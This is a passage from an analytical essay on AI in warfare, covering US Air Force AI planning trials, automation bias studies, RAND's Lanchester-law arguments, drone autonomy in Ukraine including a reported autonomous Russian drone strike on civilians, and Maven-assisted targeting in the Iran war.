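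Ohlund acknowledged other limits, including that the organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people misremembered them, an error the software did not make. But the company with the 97 percent tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to redo that work whenever the data changed. Richards and Arrington make the same point, and note that one operator called some of the machine's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

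The speed advantage is too large for these caveats to explain, and the 48 percent figure shows that trained people can perform badly outside their specialty. One battle manager in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, and that the trial had made him consider satellites where he would normally have sent an aircraft. This gives some support to the idea that AI could supply skills a force lacks. The infrared example is a reason for caution, because the crew that most needs help with weapons is also the least able to notice a bad suggestion.

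In 2026 the Air Force started connecting the tools. Its May experiment, a "Multi-Decision" version of the MASH sprints, passed the work through three programs from different developers. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second chose the weapons, and the third added supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said his team completed five or six assignments in the time it had needed for one a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the 2025 results.

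Small error rates matter more when tools are connected. If each of three programs is right 97 percent of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, all three will be right 91 percent of the time. The Air Force counts 13 steps on the way to an executable plan, and drafting courses of action is one of them. If each step were right 97 percent of the time, all 13 would be right only about two-thirds of the time. People can catch errors between steps, but checking uses up some of the time the software saved.

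A later DASH trial added rules of engagement that changed while crews were working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speeds or error rates for it. Ohlund described the trial as a move "beyond simple, reactive scenarios" toward problems with no perfect answer, which suggests that the earlier trials tested the easier part of planning.

### Who changes their mind when a machine disagrees

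A crew with good software can still go wrong by following bad advice, which researchers call automation bias, or by ignoring good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

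In their experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, the cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and give an answer. In most rounds they then got a second opinion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same tasks in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or younger and had some university education.

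The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The rates were 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for the public in the paper's main comparison, but 14 and 23 percent in its summary table. In both cases, the cadets switched at roughly three-fifths of the public's rate. They responded almost the same way to AI and human advisers, but switched almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The description of the adviser's testing barely affected the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, perhaps because West Point teaches them about AI.

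At least part of this has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The researchers say their statistical tests control for individual differences, but the raw switching rates can't separate good judgment about AI from skill at recognizing aircraft. The public also answered three years before the cadets did, when chatbots were not yet in wide use.

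The cadets' attention to testing is also less reassuring than it seems, because a "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than an untested one. The researchers varied the label and the accuracy independently. Trusting a label is sensible when honest testers wrote it, but an officer in the field may have only the manufacturer's word, and would do better to track how often the system has been wrong.

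Kahn and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people make more automation errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A tool that is right 97 percent of the time may therefore be harder to supervise than one that is right 70 percent of the time, because its users stop expecting mistakes. Two-week trials with developers nearby are too short to reveal this complacency. The cadets who identified airplanes in a survey had no lives at stake, so evidence of how people defer to AI in real strikes has to come from the record of those strikes.

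### RAND's four competitions

In a more speculative RAND report from January 2026, Heitzenrater and colleagues offer a framework and a preliminary assessment of four contests within war. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they ask what would happen if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. The Nellis trials show that current software doesn't remove it, but the assumption is still useful because any difficulty that remains when intelligence is unlimited must have another cause.

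In the contest between hiding and finding, RAND researchers think AI could thicken the fog of war instead of lifting it, because the side that is hiding can use AI too, and even a superintelligent system can't analyze information it doesn't have. They imagine "fog of war machines" that would direct decoys, broadcast false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead.

Suppose 50 real vehicles stand among 450 decoys. An attacker who can't tell them apart will waste nine missiles out of ten. If better software recognizes 90 percent of the decoys, 45 remain, and more than half the missiles will hit real vehicles. The defender must then build better decoys or many more of them. The outcome depends on what decoys and sensors cost and on which side improves faster.

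The RAND paper also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard," meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than the one about missing information. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, but companies find good routes every day because they don't need perfect ones. An army that finds most of the enemy's vehicles may not need a perfect picture either.

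The report predicts that armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to reach it, rather than rely on a single AI general or on swarms that make all their own decisions. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, so they would still need to divide the work even if AI made both more intelligent. Scharre suggests instead that software able to coordinate thousands of vehicles could make the present hierarchy a hindrance. The disagreement is largely about communications. With reliable links, units could share what they know and headquarters could direct far more of the fight, but an enemy has a strong incentive to jam them.

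In cyberspace, attackers now have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND researchers expect AI to help defenders more in the long run by producing software with fewer flaws. Armed forces would see this benefit slowly because they keep ships and aircraft, and the old code inside them, for decades. Attackers can also target defensive AI, since taking over the program that monitors a network lets them see and hide a great deal.

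### Quantity, quality and the square law

The fourth contest, between quantity and quality, is where RAND makes its boldest claim, that AI could let cheap forces beat better ones at lower cost. It relies on Lanchester's square law. Dividing one of the two loss equations given earlier by the other removes time:

dA/dB = bB/(aA), so aA dA = bB dB

Integrating both sides shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's fighting strength is therefore the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The stronger side wins, and the difference in strength determines how many of its units survive. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A force outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as good to match the enemy's strength, since 9 × 1² = 1 × 3².

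The RAND paper illustrates this with the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that it rates as about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage. The paper suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent.

In their modern example, 300 autonomous jets fight 950 cheaper drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The square root of the difference, 92,500, gives about 304 surviving drones once all 300 jets are destroyed. ScienceBlog describes each jet as killing nine enemies for every one it loses, but in this battle the jets kill only about two drones for each jet lost. The nine-to-one rate would apply only at the start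 of a fight between equal numbers.

The result is sensitive to small changes. With 850 drones instead of 950, the jets win and about 99 of them survive. The result also assumes that all 950 drones can fight at once. Suppose they instead arrive in three waves of 300 and a last group of 50, perhaps because jamming or crowded airspace keeps the rest away. The jets lose about 17 aircraft to the first wave and slightly more to each of the next two, but they destroy all 950 drones and about 244 jets survive.

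Real battles are usually more like this second version than the first. Soldiers take cover, so the enemy can't shoot at all of them, and hills, range and confusion keep part of a large force out of the fight. This makes it less surprising that, as the Dupuy Institute points out, nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory. The Me 262 is a poor example of the equation. Numbers helped the Americans, but their pilots also often caught the jets while they were taking off or landing, when they were slow, and the equation doesn't account for that tactic. Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots as well.

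Lanchester also had a linear law, in which a force's strength is proportional to its numbers. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery. One can model cases between the linear and square laws by raising numbers to a power between one and two. RAND's 950 drones win only if that power is above about 1.9, which requires almost no cover or delay.

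The argument about cost is stronger. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The table combines this price difference with the ninefold gap in quality.

| How much numbers count | Drones needed to match 300 jets | Price of those drones, in crewed jets |
|---|---|---|
| Square law (power of 2) | 900 | About 190 |
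| Halfway between (power of 1.5) | About 1,300 | About 275 |
| Linear law (power of 1) | 2,700 | About 575 |

Matching the jets with drones is cheaper even at the halfway point, though not under the linear law. However, the calculation combines two unrelated figures. The ninefold gap comes from 1945 aircraft, and nobody knows how many Valkyries would equal one J-20. The price also excludes the bases, spare parts and communications that a thousand aircraft need. On the other hand, drones need no pilot training, and an air force can store them for years, like missiles.

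So the square law is a weak basis for predicting that a swarm will win, but it does show the need to measure how many of a force's drones can fight at the same time. If most of them can, numbers will count heavily. Open sky and open sea offer less cover than a forest, so RAND's argument should apply better there than to infantry. An air force's ability to get hundreds of drones to the right place together depends on force employment, the factor Biddle emphasizes. RAND partly agrees, since it calls exploiting AI as much an organizational challenge as a technological one.

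### A better test

The Nellis judges scored a plan as viable if it could work with the fuel, aircraft and time available. A viable plan can still be bad if the enemy expects it. If both sides use similar software, each may be able to guess the other's top-ranked option by running the same problem. Testing this would require an opposing team that has its own AI and is free to deceive, change its tactics and corrupt the data.

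Other omitted factors would change the results in different directions. Jamming would hurt software that needs a network. Fatigue would hurt people more. One-hour runs hardly measure it, whereas a real staff may work through the night for weeks. Politics would complicate the task, for example when an ally refuses the use of its bases or a government rules out a target halfway through planning.

The larger gap is that none of these trials varied skill and AI separately, as the simulation of 73 Easting did for skill and thermal sights. An experiment could do this by comparing experienced and inexperienced staffs, each with and without AI. The organizers would assign the AI at random and have every staff fight the same opponents. Judges who didn't know which staffs had AI would score battles won and losses suffered.

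In a hypothetical case, inexperienced staffs win 30 percent of their battles without AI and experienced staffs win 60 percent. If AI raises those rates to 60 and 65 percent, it is substituting for skill, and weak armies have the most to gain. If it raises them to 35 and 80 percent, skill and AI each make the other more effective, as Biddle found for skill and weapons in the 1991 Gulf War.

Such a test would be expensive, because luck plays a large part in battles and it would take hundreds of runs to tell these two patterns apart with any confidence. Richards and Arrington propose a cheaper start, in which the Pentagon makes one headquarters a testbed for a smaller, AI-assisted staff. They worry that such a staff may lack the depth to cope when a network fails or a section chief is lost during a crisis. A second headquarters of similar quality, working without the software, would provide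 a comparison. After several months, the organizers should also switch the software off without warning to find out whether the first staff can still plan.

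## Drones and autonomy in Ukraine

The planners in the Air Force trials had no enemy trying to outwit them. In Ukraine, two large armies have been adapting to each other since February 2022, and they have used far more drones than armies did in any earlier war. Cheap drones have clearly changed how soldiers fight and die. The war provides much less evidence about AI, because people still steer most of those drones.

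### Two early readings

Biddle argued in Military Times in August 2023 that the tools in Ukraine were sometimes new but the results mostly weren't. Tank losses were also heavy in both world wars, and few people then called the tank obsolete, whereas many observers took the losses in Ukraine as a sign that it was finished. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with. In 1943, Germany lost 113 percent of the number of tanks it had owned at the start of the year, and in 1944 it lost 122 percent. Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918.

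A published objection to the Amiens figure is that most of those tanks broke down. If so, the figure mainly reflects the mechanical reliability of 1918 tanks rather than how deadly the battlefield was. Biddle's argument does not depend on it, because the figures from the Second World War also support his point. But those percentages depend on production as well as danger. Germany could lose more than 100 percent of its tanks only because its factories kept delivering new ones.

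Biddle also compared artillery casualty rates across wars. If artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, and if Ukraine's estimate of those casualties was right, Ukrainian guns had inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about two in the First World War and three in the Second. Biddle saw a slow, nearly steady rise and credited adaptation with limiting it. For example, Russia jammed the satellite signals that guided American rockets, and troops on both sides spread out and hid, as his theory of the modern system predicts.

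*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers the war up to August 2023 and reaches a similar conclusion. Drones mattered most for scouting and for spotting artillery targets. A first-person-view drone could reach about six times as far as the best antitank missile, but at best it usually disabled a tank, which artillery then had to destroy. Several pilots might coordinate their drones through software or messaging apps, but the drones didn't coordinate on their own. Each side quickly copied the other's ideas because many of the parts were commercial. CNAS left open the possibility that more autonomous and better-connected drones would one day revolutionize warfare.

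### What changed after 2023

Both early accounts describe a war in which artillery caused most of the deaths. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army (Molloy, 2026), reports that by mid-2026 small drones were causing about 80 percent of casualties and 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses. Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Molloy's 38 interviewees included drone operators and manufacturers, who have reason to think well of drones, but their enthusiasm alone can't explain a shift this large. CNAS's judgment that small drones were no substitute for artillery is out of date, at least for casualties.

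We can roughly extend Biddle's artillery comparison to drones. Ukraine reported about 1,200 Russian casualties a day in late December 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Dispersion Paradox* (2026), or about 37,000 a month. If drones caused 80 percent of them, 200,000 drones caused about 30,000 casualties, or 15 per hundred drones. This figure is only a rough guide because it combines one month's casualties with a year's average drone use. It suggests that a drone causes perhaps twice as many casualties as a shell did in 2023. The number of drones grew far more, about twentyfold in a year.

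The Ukrainian army also reorganized, creating a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. The army once had no formal specialty for drone operators, but Molloy reports that it now has several and that brigades have their own drone companies. The army created the new branch within about a year of Ukraine's failed 2023 counteroffensive, which fits the prediction that an army in danger of losing will reorganize quickly.

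### The case for a revolution

Zagorodnyuk argues that an RMA is under way because of "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. After the Gulf War, Western armed forces bought small numbers of expensive guided weapons and expected accuracy to make up for the lack of quantity. Ukraine now has both accuracy and quantity. It reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, though Molloy gives 4.5 million for first-person-view drones alone. Zagorodnyuk says drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties.

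Taken literally, these figures mean that the average member of a drone unit causes 16 times as many casualties as the average member of any other unit. This exaggerates the difference, because infantry keep the Russians from overrunning the pilots, and other troops supply and scout for them. Drones also film many of their own hits, which makes casualties easier to attribute to them than to mines or shells. Even so, only an enormous correction would make drones look like a minor weapon.

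Zagorodnyuk describes how this affects operations. Ukraine's Delta software merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into a shared picture, so a unit can strike a target within minutes of its detection. Troops who gather for a large attack often suffer losses before they meet enemy infantry. Other drones hit depots, command posts and reserves 30 to 300 kilometers behind the front, a job NATO usually gives to aircraft and missiles. Control of the air has also split by altitude, so a force can keep enemy jets away while drones still hunt its soldiers from a hundred meters up.

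This is good evidence that one established method, the massed armored assault, no longer works on this front. Zagorodnyuk thinks the change currently favors defenders, whereas most earlier revolutions helped attackers. That would explain why neither army has won decisively. His case would be weaker if a better army could still attack successfully while facing the same drones.

### Have drones stopped maneuver, or replaced it?

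In 2025, Salinas and LeVay argued that drones were at the forefront of a military revolution, but they withdrew the claim in February 2026. They now attribute the drones' success to poor Russian maneuver, drawing a comparison with medieval cavalry, and think a more capable army could fare better against drones.

In 2022 the Russian columns advancing on Kyiv outran their supplies, and their infantry failed to protect the armor. The Russian air force neither supported the columns reliably nor suppressed Ukraine's air defenses. Russia dug in after its early offensives failed, and troops in fixed positions are easy targets for drones. Salinas and LeVay expect a well-trained force with air support to drive drone pilots from their positions and disable their launch sites. They also note that no two large forces equipped with drones have yet fought on the move without prepared defenses.

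New evidence from Ukraine didn't change the minds of Salinas and his co-authors. Salinas had been reading military history for his doctoral exams and came away convinced that training, leadership and institutions matter more than weapons. They also concede that Western analysts, including themselves, may have judged Russia too quickly by a standard that prizes maneuver and low casualties.

Poor maneuver explains the failed attack on Kyiv in 2022 well, since first-person-view drones were not yet common. It explains later years less well. Ukraine's own offensive stalled in the summer of 2023, so the problem isn't only Russian. Poor maneuver may have created the stalemate, but drones may now be prolonging it by destroying forces that try to concentrate.

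Nick Carter, who led the British armed forces until 2021, takes a position close to Salinas and LeVay's in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026). He argues that Ukraine uses drones to replace the artillery and infantry it lacks, and that so far they have produced only stalemate. He compares the present with 1916, when Britain had tanks but hadn't yet learned to combine them with infantry, artillery and aircraft. He lists Ukraine's 2024 attack into Russia's Kursk region among the few exceptions to the static fighting. Drones were already common then, so Kursk shows that surprise against a weakly held border could still work. But Ukraine had lost most of the ground it took there by the spring of 2025.

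### Does dispersion still protect troops?

Biddle's theory depends on soldiers being able to survive by spreading out and hiding. By 2025 Russian troops were doing this systematically. They attacked in groups of four to six, moved at night, 200 to 400 meters at a time, wore thermal camouflage, and sheltered in small concealed holes. Yet reported casualties stayed high. The defense analyst Branko Ruzic, writing in Small Wars Journal, suggests that constant surveillance may have turned dispersion from a protection into a danger.

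A company that attacks together is easy to see, but it may be exposed for only 10 to 20 minutes. Six soldiers creeping through rubble might show themselves a dozen times in two hours. No single glimpse gives a drone pilot a clear shot, but software could combine the glimpses and predict where the soldiers will appear next. The six soldiers also have no other troops close enough to shoot at the drones or jam them.

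If 100 soldiers cross a field together in 15 minutes, they spend a total of 1,500 soldier-minutes exposed. If they cross in 20 groups of five and each group takes two hours, the total is 12,000. Dispersion then helps only if it cuts each soldier's danger per minute by more than a factor of eight.

Dispersion might protect troops against artillery, but it helps less against small drones. A drone usually attacks one vehicle or a few soldiers, so its effect depends less than a shell's on targets being close together. Dispersion still forces the defender to use a drone on each small group, which was useful when drones were scarce but offers less protection against an army that uses 200,000 a month.

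Ruzic acknowledges that the data don't prove his hypothesis. A daily casualty total can stay high because more soldiers are attacking, even if each is safer than before. Ukraine also had more drones in late 2025, and Russian troops may have been less well trained. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare casualties per soldier exposed for groups of different sizes. The Russians had stopped attacking in larger groups because drones were inflicting heavy losses on them. Dispersion may therefore protect troops less than it used to and still be better than bunching up.

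Dispersion can also weaken a defense. In July 2025, near Borova, Ukrainian air and ground drones attacked isolated Russian positions until the defenders held up cardboard signs to surrender to the drones. Ukrainian infantry then took over the positions without a fight. This episode counts against Biddle's theory, according to which dispersed troops should remain able to fight. But it is a single episode, and the modern system also relies on cover and on units that support one another, which these defenders lacked.

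### How much of this is AI?

Much of the argument about drones has little to do with AI. Forces in Ukraine use four kinds of drone control, and software selects the target in only one of them.

| Control | Who chooses the target | Effect of jamming | Use by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | The pilot | Can cut the link at any moment | Very common |
| Fiber-optic cable | The pilot | None on the link | Established on both sides |
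| Automated final approach | The pilot, who then hands over to software | Little once the software has locked on | In use at scale |
| Autonomous targeting | Software, within limits people set before launch | None, if there is no link to jam | Tests and limited use |

Fiber-optic drones avoid jamming without using AI. They unspool a cable about as thin as a hair, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture. Automated guidance also solves part of the jamming problem.

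Ruzic reports that autonomous systems hit their targets 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 50 percent for manual pilots. That would mean 1.6 to 4.5 times as many hits per drone. The comparison may overstate the software's advantage if the higher figure counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, or if the best units get the newest equipment. Even a 4.5-fold gain would be much smaller than the twentyfold increase in the number of drones Ukraine used each month.

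Automated guidance may matter more because it can replace some of a pilot's training. CNAS found in 2024 that pilots had to be very skilled to steer a fast drone into the weak part of a tank. Software that steers the drone for the last few hundred meters lets less experienced pilots do the job.

True swarming is rare. Ruzic says Ukraine tested swarms of 8 to 25 drones in more than 100 operations during 2025, with AI handling navigation and targeting. At 25 drones each, 100 operations would have used 2,500 drones, about 0.1% of the roughly 2.4 million Ukraine used that year. Even Zagorodnyuk says that fully autonomous weapons often fall short of expectations.

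An officer trained in 2020 would recognize the trenches and minefields in Ukraine, but might be baffled to see assaults by only four men and supply trucks in danger many kilometers from the front. Nearly all of these changes would have happened even if every drone had been remote-controlled.

### Autonomous drones in combat

There is some evidence that both sides have let drones choose their own targets. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found a capable onboard computer but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. The drones also seemed to use visual markings to fly in coordinated groups. Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington,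 describes this as "functional independence at the tactical edge", which is well short of automating the whole kill chain, from finding targets to assessing strikes.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry, as saying that the operators had no connection to the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed." The test involved ten drones and was apparently a one-off. The account comes from someone in the industry and surfaced two years later, so it needs independent confirmation.

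The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A Molniya drone exploded near a gas station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each.

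The computer's data wasn't encrypted. According to Ukrainian officials, it included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. An operator had apparently sent it to a particular gas station, where it was supposed to find the propane tanks by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

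Reporters photographed the modules inside two other Russian drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the Times didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of its software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. An Nvidia module alone is weak evidence that a drone had no pilot, since a piloted drone could use one for its final approach. The missing antennas and the radio silence are stronger evidence, because together they mean a pilot would have had no obvious way to steer the drone that killed them.

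Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise says the deaths are believed to be the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. But Bondar had reported in April that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, so the July attack may be only the first well-documented case.

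A person chose the gas station and the drone chose the exact target there, so it fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, though its task was narrow. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating every fuel canister as a target probably amounts to a war crime, even though the civilians weren't the target. The attack failed as a military test. The drone missed, and a conventional drone with the gas station's coordinates might have done as well or better. Meduza reports that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and that Ukraine was running its own tests in occupied Crimea.

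### The front in late 2026

By the fall of 2026 Russia was losing more soldiers than at any earlier point in the war and gaining almost no ground. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front, found that Russia lost more territory than it consolidated in October, for the second month in a row. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) quotes ISW's judgment that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theater.

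Counts for November differ on which side gained ground. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that ISW gave Russia a net gain of just under 20 square kilometers. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometers and that Russia had a net loss. Both figures are less than 0.02 percent of Ukraine's area. It is often unclear who holds a field when small groups slip past each other's positions.

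*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reported a sixth straight weekly net loss for Russia at the end of November, though the smallest of the six. The newsletter judged that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength. Ukraine gained no ground that week either.

Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties in November at 68,104 killed and wounded, a monthly record, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026). That is about 2,270 a day, nearly twice the rate of December 2025. According to ISW, Russia seized or consolidated about 197 square kilometers that month, before subtracting territory it lost elsewhere. Russia therefore suffered roughly 350 casualties per square kilometer.

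These casualty figures come from one side of the war. *Russia suffers record troop losses in one day* (Cole, 2026) mentions reportedly hacked Russian government data that indicate as many as 450,000 Russian dead. Ukraine's count of Russian killed and wounded was then about 1.6 million, which would mean about 2.6 wounded for each death, a plausible ratio. If the leaked data are genuine, the Ukrainian total is probably the right order of magnitude. Daily and monthly records are much harder to check.

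The surge in casualties could come from more Russian attacks as well as better drones, since more attacks against the same defenses would produce more casualties. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, notes that Russia also stepped up its attacks before earlier peace efforts, and November's record came just before talks in Abu Dhabi. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported a record 801 Russians killed or wounded in a day that same weekend, when the total for all Ukrainian forces reached 2,980. These numbers are consistent with the 80 percent figure because ordinary brigades also fly drones.

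Tank losses have become a worse measure of how dangerous the battlefield is. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) lists 12,507 Russian tanks and 179,599 trucks, fuel tankers and other vehicles lost since 2022, or about 14 vehicles per tank. On November 24, the losses were 515 vehicles and 14 tanks, or about 37 vehicles per tank. One day's losses don't establish a trend, but an army that attacks on foot in small groups exposes few tanks and still needs trucks. A low rate of tank losses could mean that tanks have become safer or that commanders no longer dare to use them.

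Casualties have been less lopsided than they appear from the Russian figures alone. CSIS estimated that Ukraine had suffered 500,000 to 600,000 casualties by December 2025, when Ukraine's count of Russian casualties was about 1.2 million. On those figures, Russia suffered between 2 and 2.4 casualties for each Ukrainian one. That is an advantage for a smaller country, but the US-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War was far greater.

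### A war without air superiority

Neither Russia's nor Ukraine's air force can operate freely over the front. An air force with that freedom might bomb the factories and roads that supply 200,000 drones a month, and protect ground troops while they overran the drone pilots. This is the main reason Salinas and LeVay doubt that the pattern in Ukraine would hold against a stronger force. Carter also warns NATO not to treat Ukraine's methods as a ready-made model.

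Zagorodnyuk answers that jets don't control the lowest layer of the air. The Kosovo war gives his claim some support, since NATO aircraft struggled to find small Serbian units, and a drone crew in a cellar is even harder to find. Depots and factories are easier targets, so air superiority would probably reduce the number of drones over weeks, but a ground attack in the first days could still meet a dense drone defense.

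The war is also a poor test of Payne's prediction that the side with better AI will win easily, because the prediction applies only when one side is clearly ahead. Both armies buy many of the same commercial parts and quickly copy each other's successes, so neither has kept a technological advantage for long. The war better supports the idea that cheap technology narrows the gap between stronger and weaker armies, since Ukraine has held off a larger army with weapons that a small workshop can build. But it has done so mostly with human pilots, and with a great deal of foreign money and intelligence.

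## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps drones through the last few hundred meters of flight. The United States and Israel have used it more to choose targets, which is where AI has changed the kill chain most. American commanders say software now does in seconds what took their staffs hours or days. The two countries relied heavily on such software in the war they began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Their air campaign began at an extremely fast pace, but the war was still going on nine months later.

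### What Maven does and where people decide

The US Air Force divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing something means pinning down where it is, and targeting it means deciding whether and how to attack it. Project Maven began with the first step, using computer vision to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Google, the Pentagon's first technology partner on the project, withdrew in 2018 after protests and that Palantir took its place. The table follows Palantir's Maven Smart System through the six steps.

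| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible vehicles, people or buildings in video and satellite images | Confirm or reject each detection |
| Fix and track | Combines drone, satellite, radar and other data on one map | Judge what the object is and whether the data are current |
| Target | Suggests and ranks targets, proposes weapons and works out fuel needs | Check the intelligence, take legal advice and approve or refuse the strike |
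| Engage | Passes the plan to the unit that will carry it out | Launch the weapon |
| Assess | Helps analysts compare images from before and after | Decide whether the strike worked and whom it harmed |

Large language models do less of the targeting work than many people assume. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude quickly reads and summarizes documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

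How much people decide also depends on the kind of target. Officers choose a "deliberate" target, such as a naval base, long before any attack. Albergotti's sources said US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had built its target list for Iran over decades. Military lawyers could examine the entries, and reviewers were supposed to check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. AI helps more with unknown or moving targets. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, before a slow staff can strike it.

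A 2019 raid in Syria shows how software and people can divide the work of targeting. While American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it.

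The software has often misidentified objects too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Computer vision has improved since then, but nobody has published comparable figures for the system used against Iran.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total reached 13,000 within a month. The average was therefore about 340 to 430 targets a day.

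The Gulf War began much more slowly. The coalition's plan for its first 24 hours in January 1991 listed about 150 targets, not counting army units and antiaircraft missile sites. NATO had 169 targets on its main list before it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, and fewer than 1,000 by the end of the campaign. The heavy bombing of Iraq in March 2003 opened with strikes on several hundred targets. Measured by number of targets, the first day against Iran was probably the most intense of the four, with several times as many as the first day in 1991.

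Over a whole month, the difference from 2003 disappears. The coalition attacked about 20,000 aim points in Iraq in roughly a month, using staff methods that required far more people. A single target, such as an airfield, may contain a dozen aim points, and many of those in Iraq were vehicles and positions that aircrews attacked to support advancing troops. Even so, a large air force could evidently hit hundreds of places a day before it had modern AI.

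Several other changes since 1991 help explain the tempo. Most American bombs in the Gulf War were unguided, so it often took several aircraft to destroy one target. With guided weapons, one aircraft can attack several targets. NATO's target list in 1999 was short partly because allied governments argued over what to bomb. Against Iran, the United States had a list that took decades to compile, and Israel was attacking at the same time.

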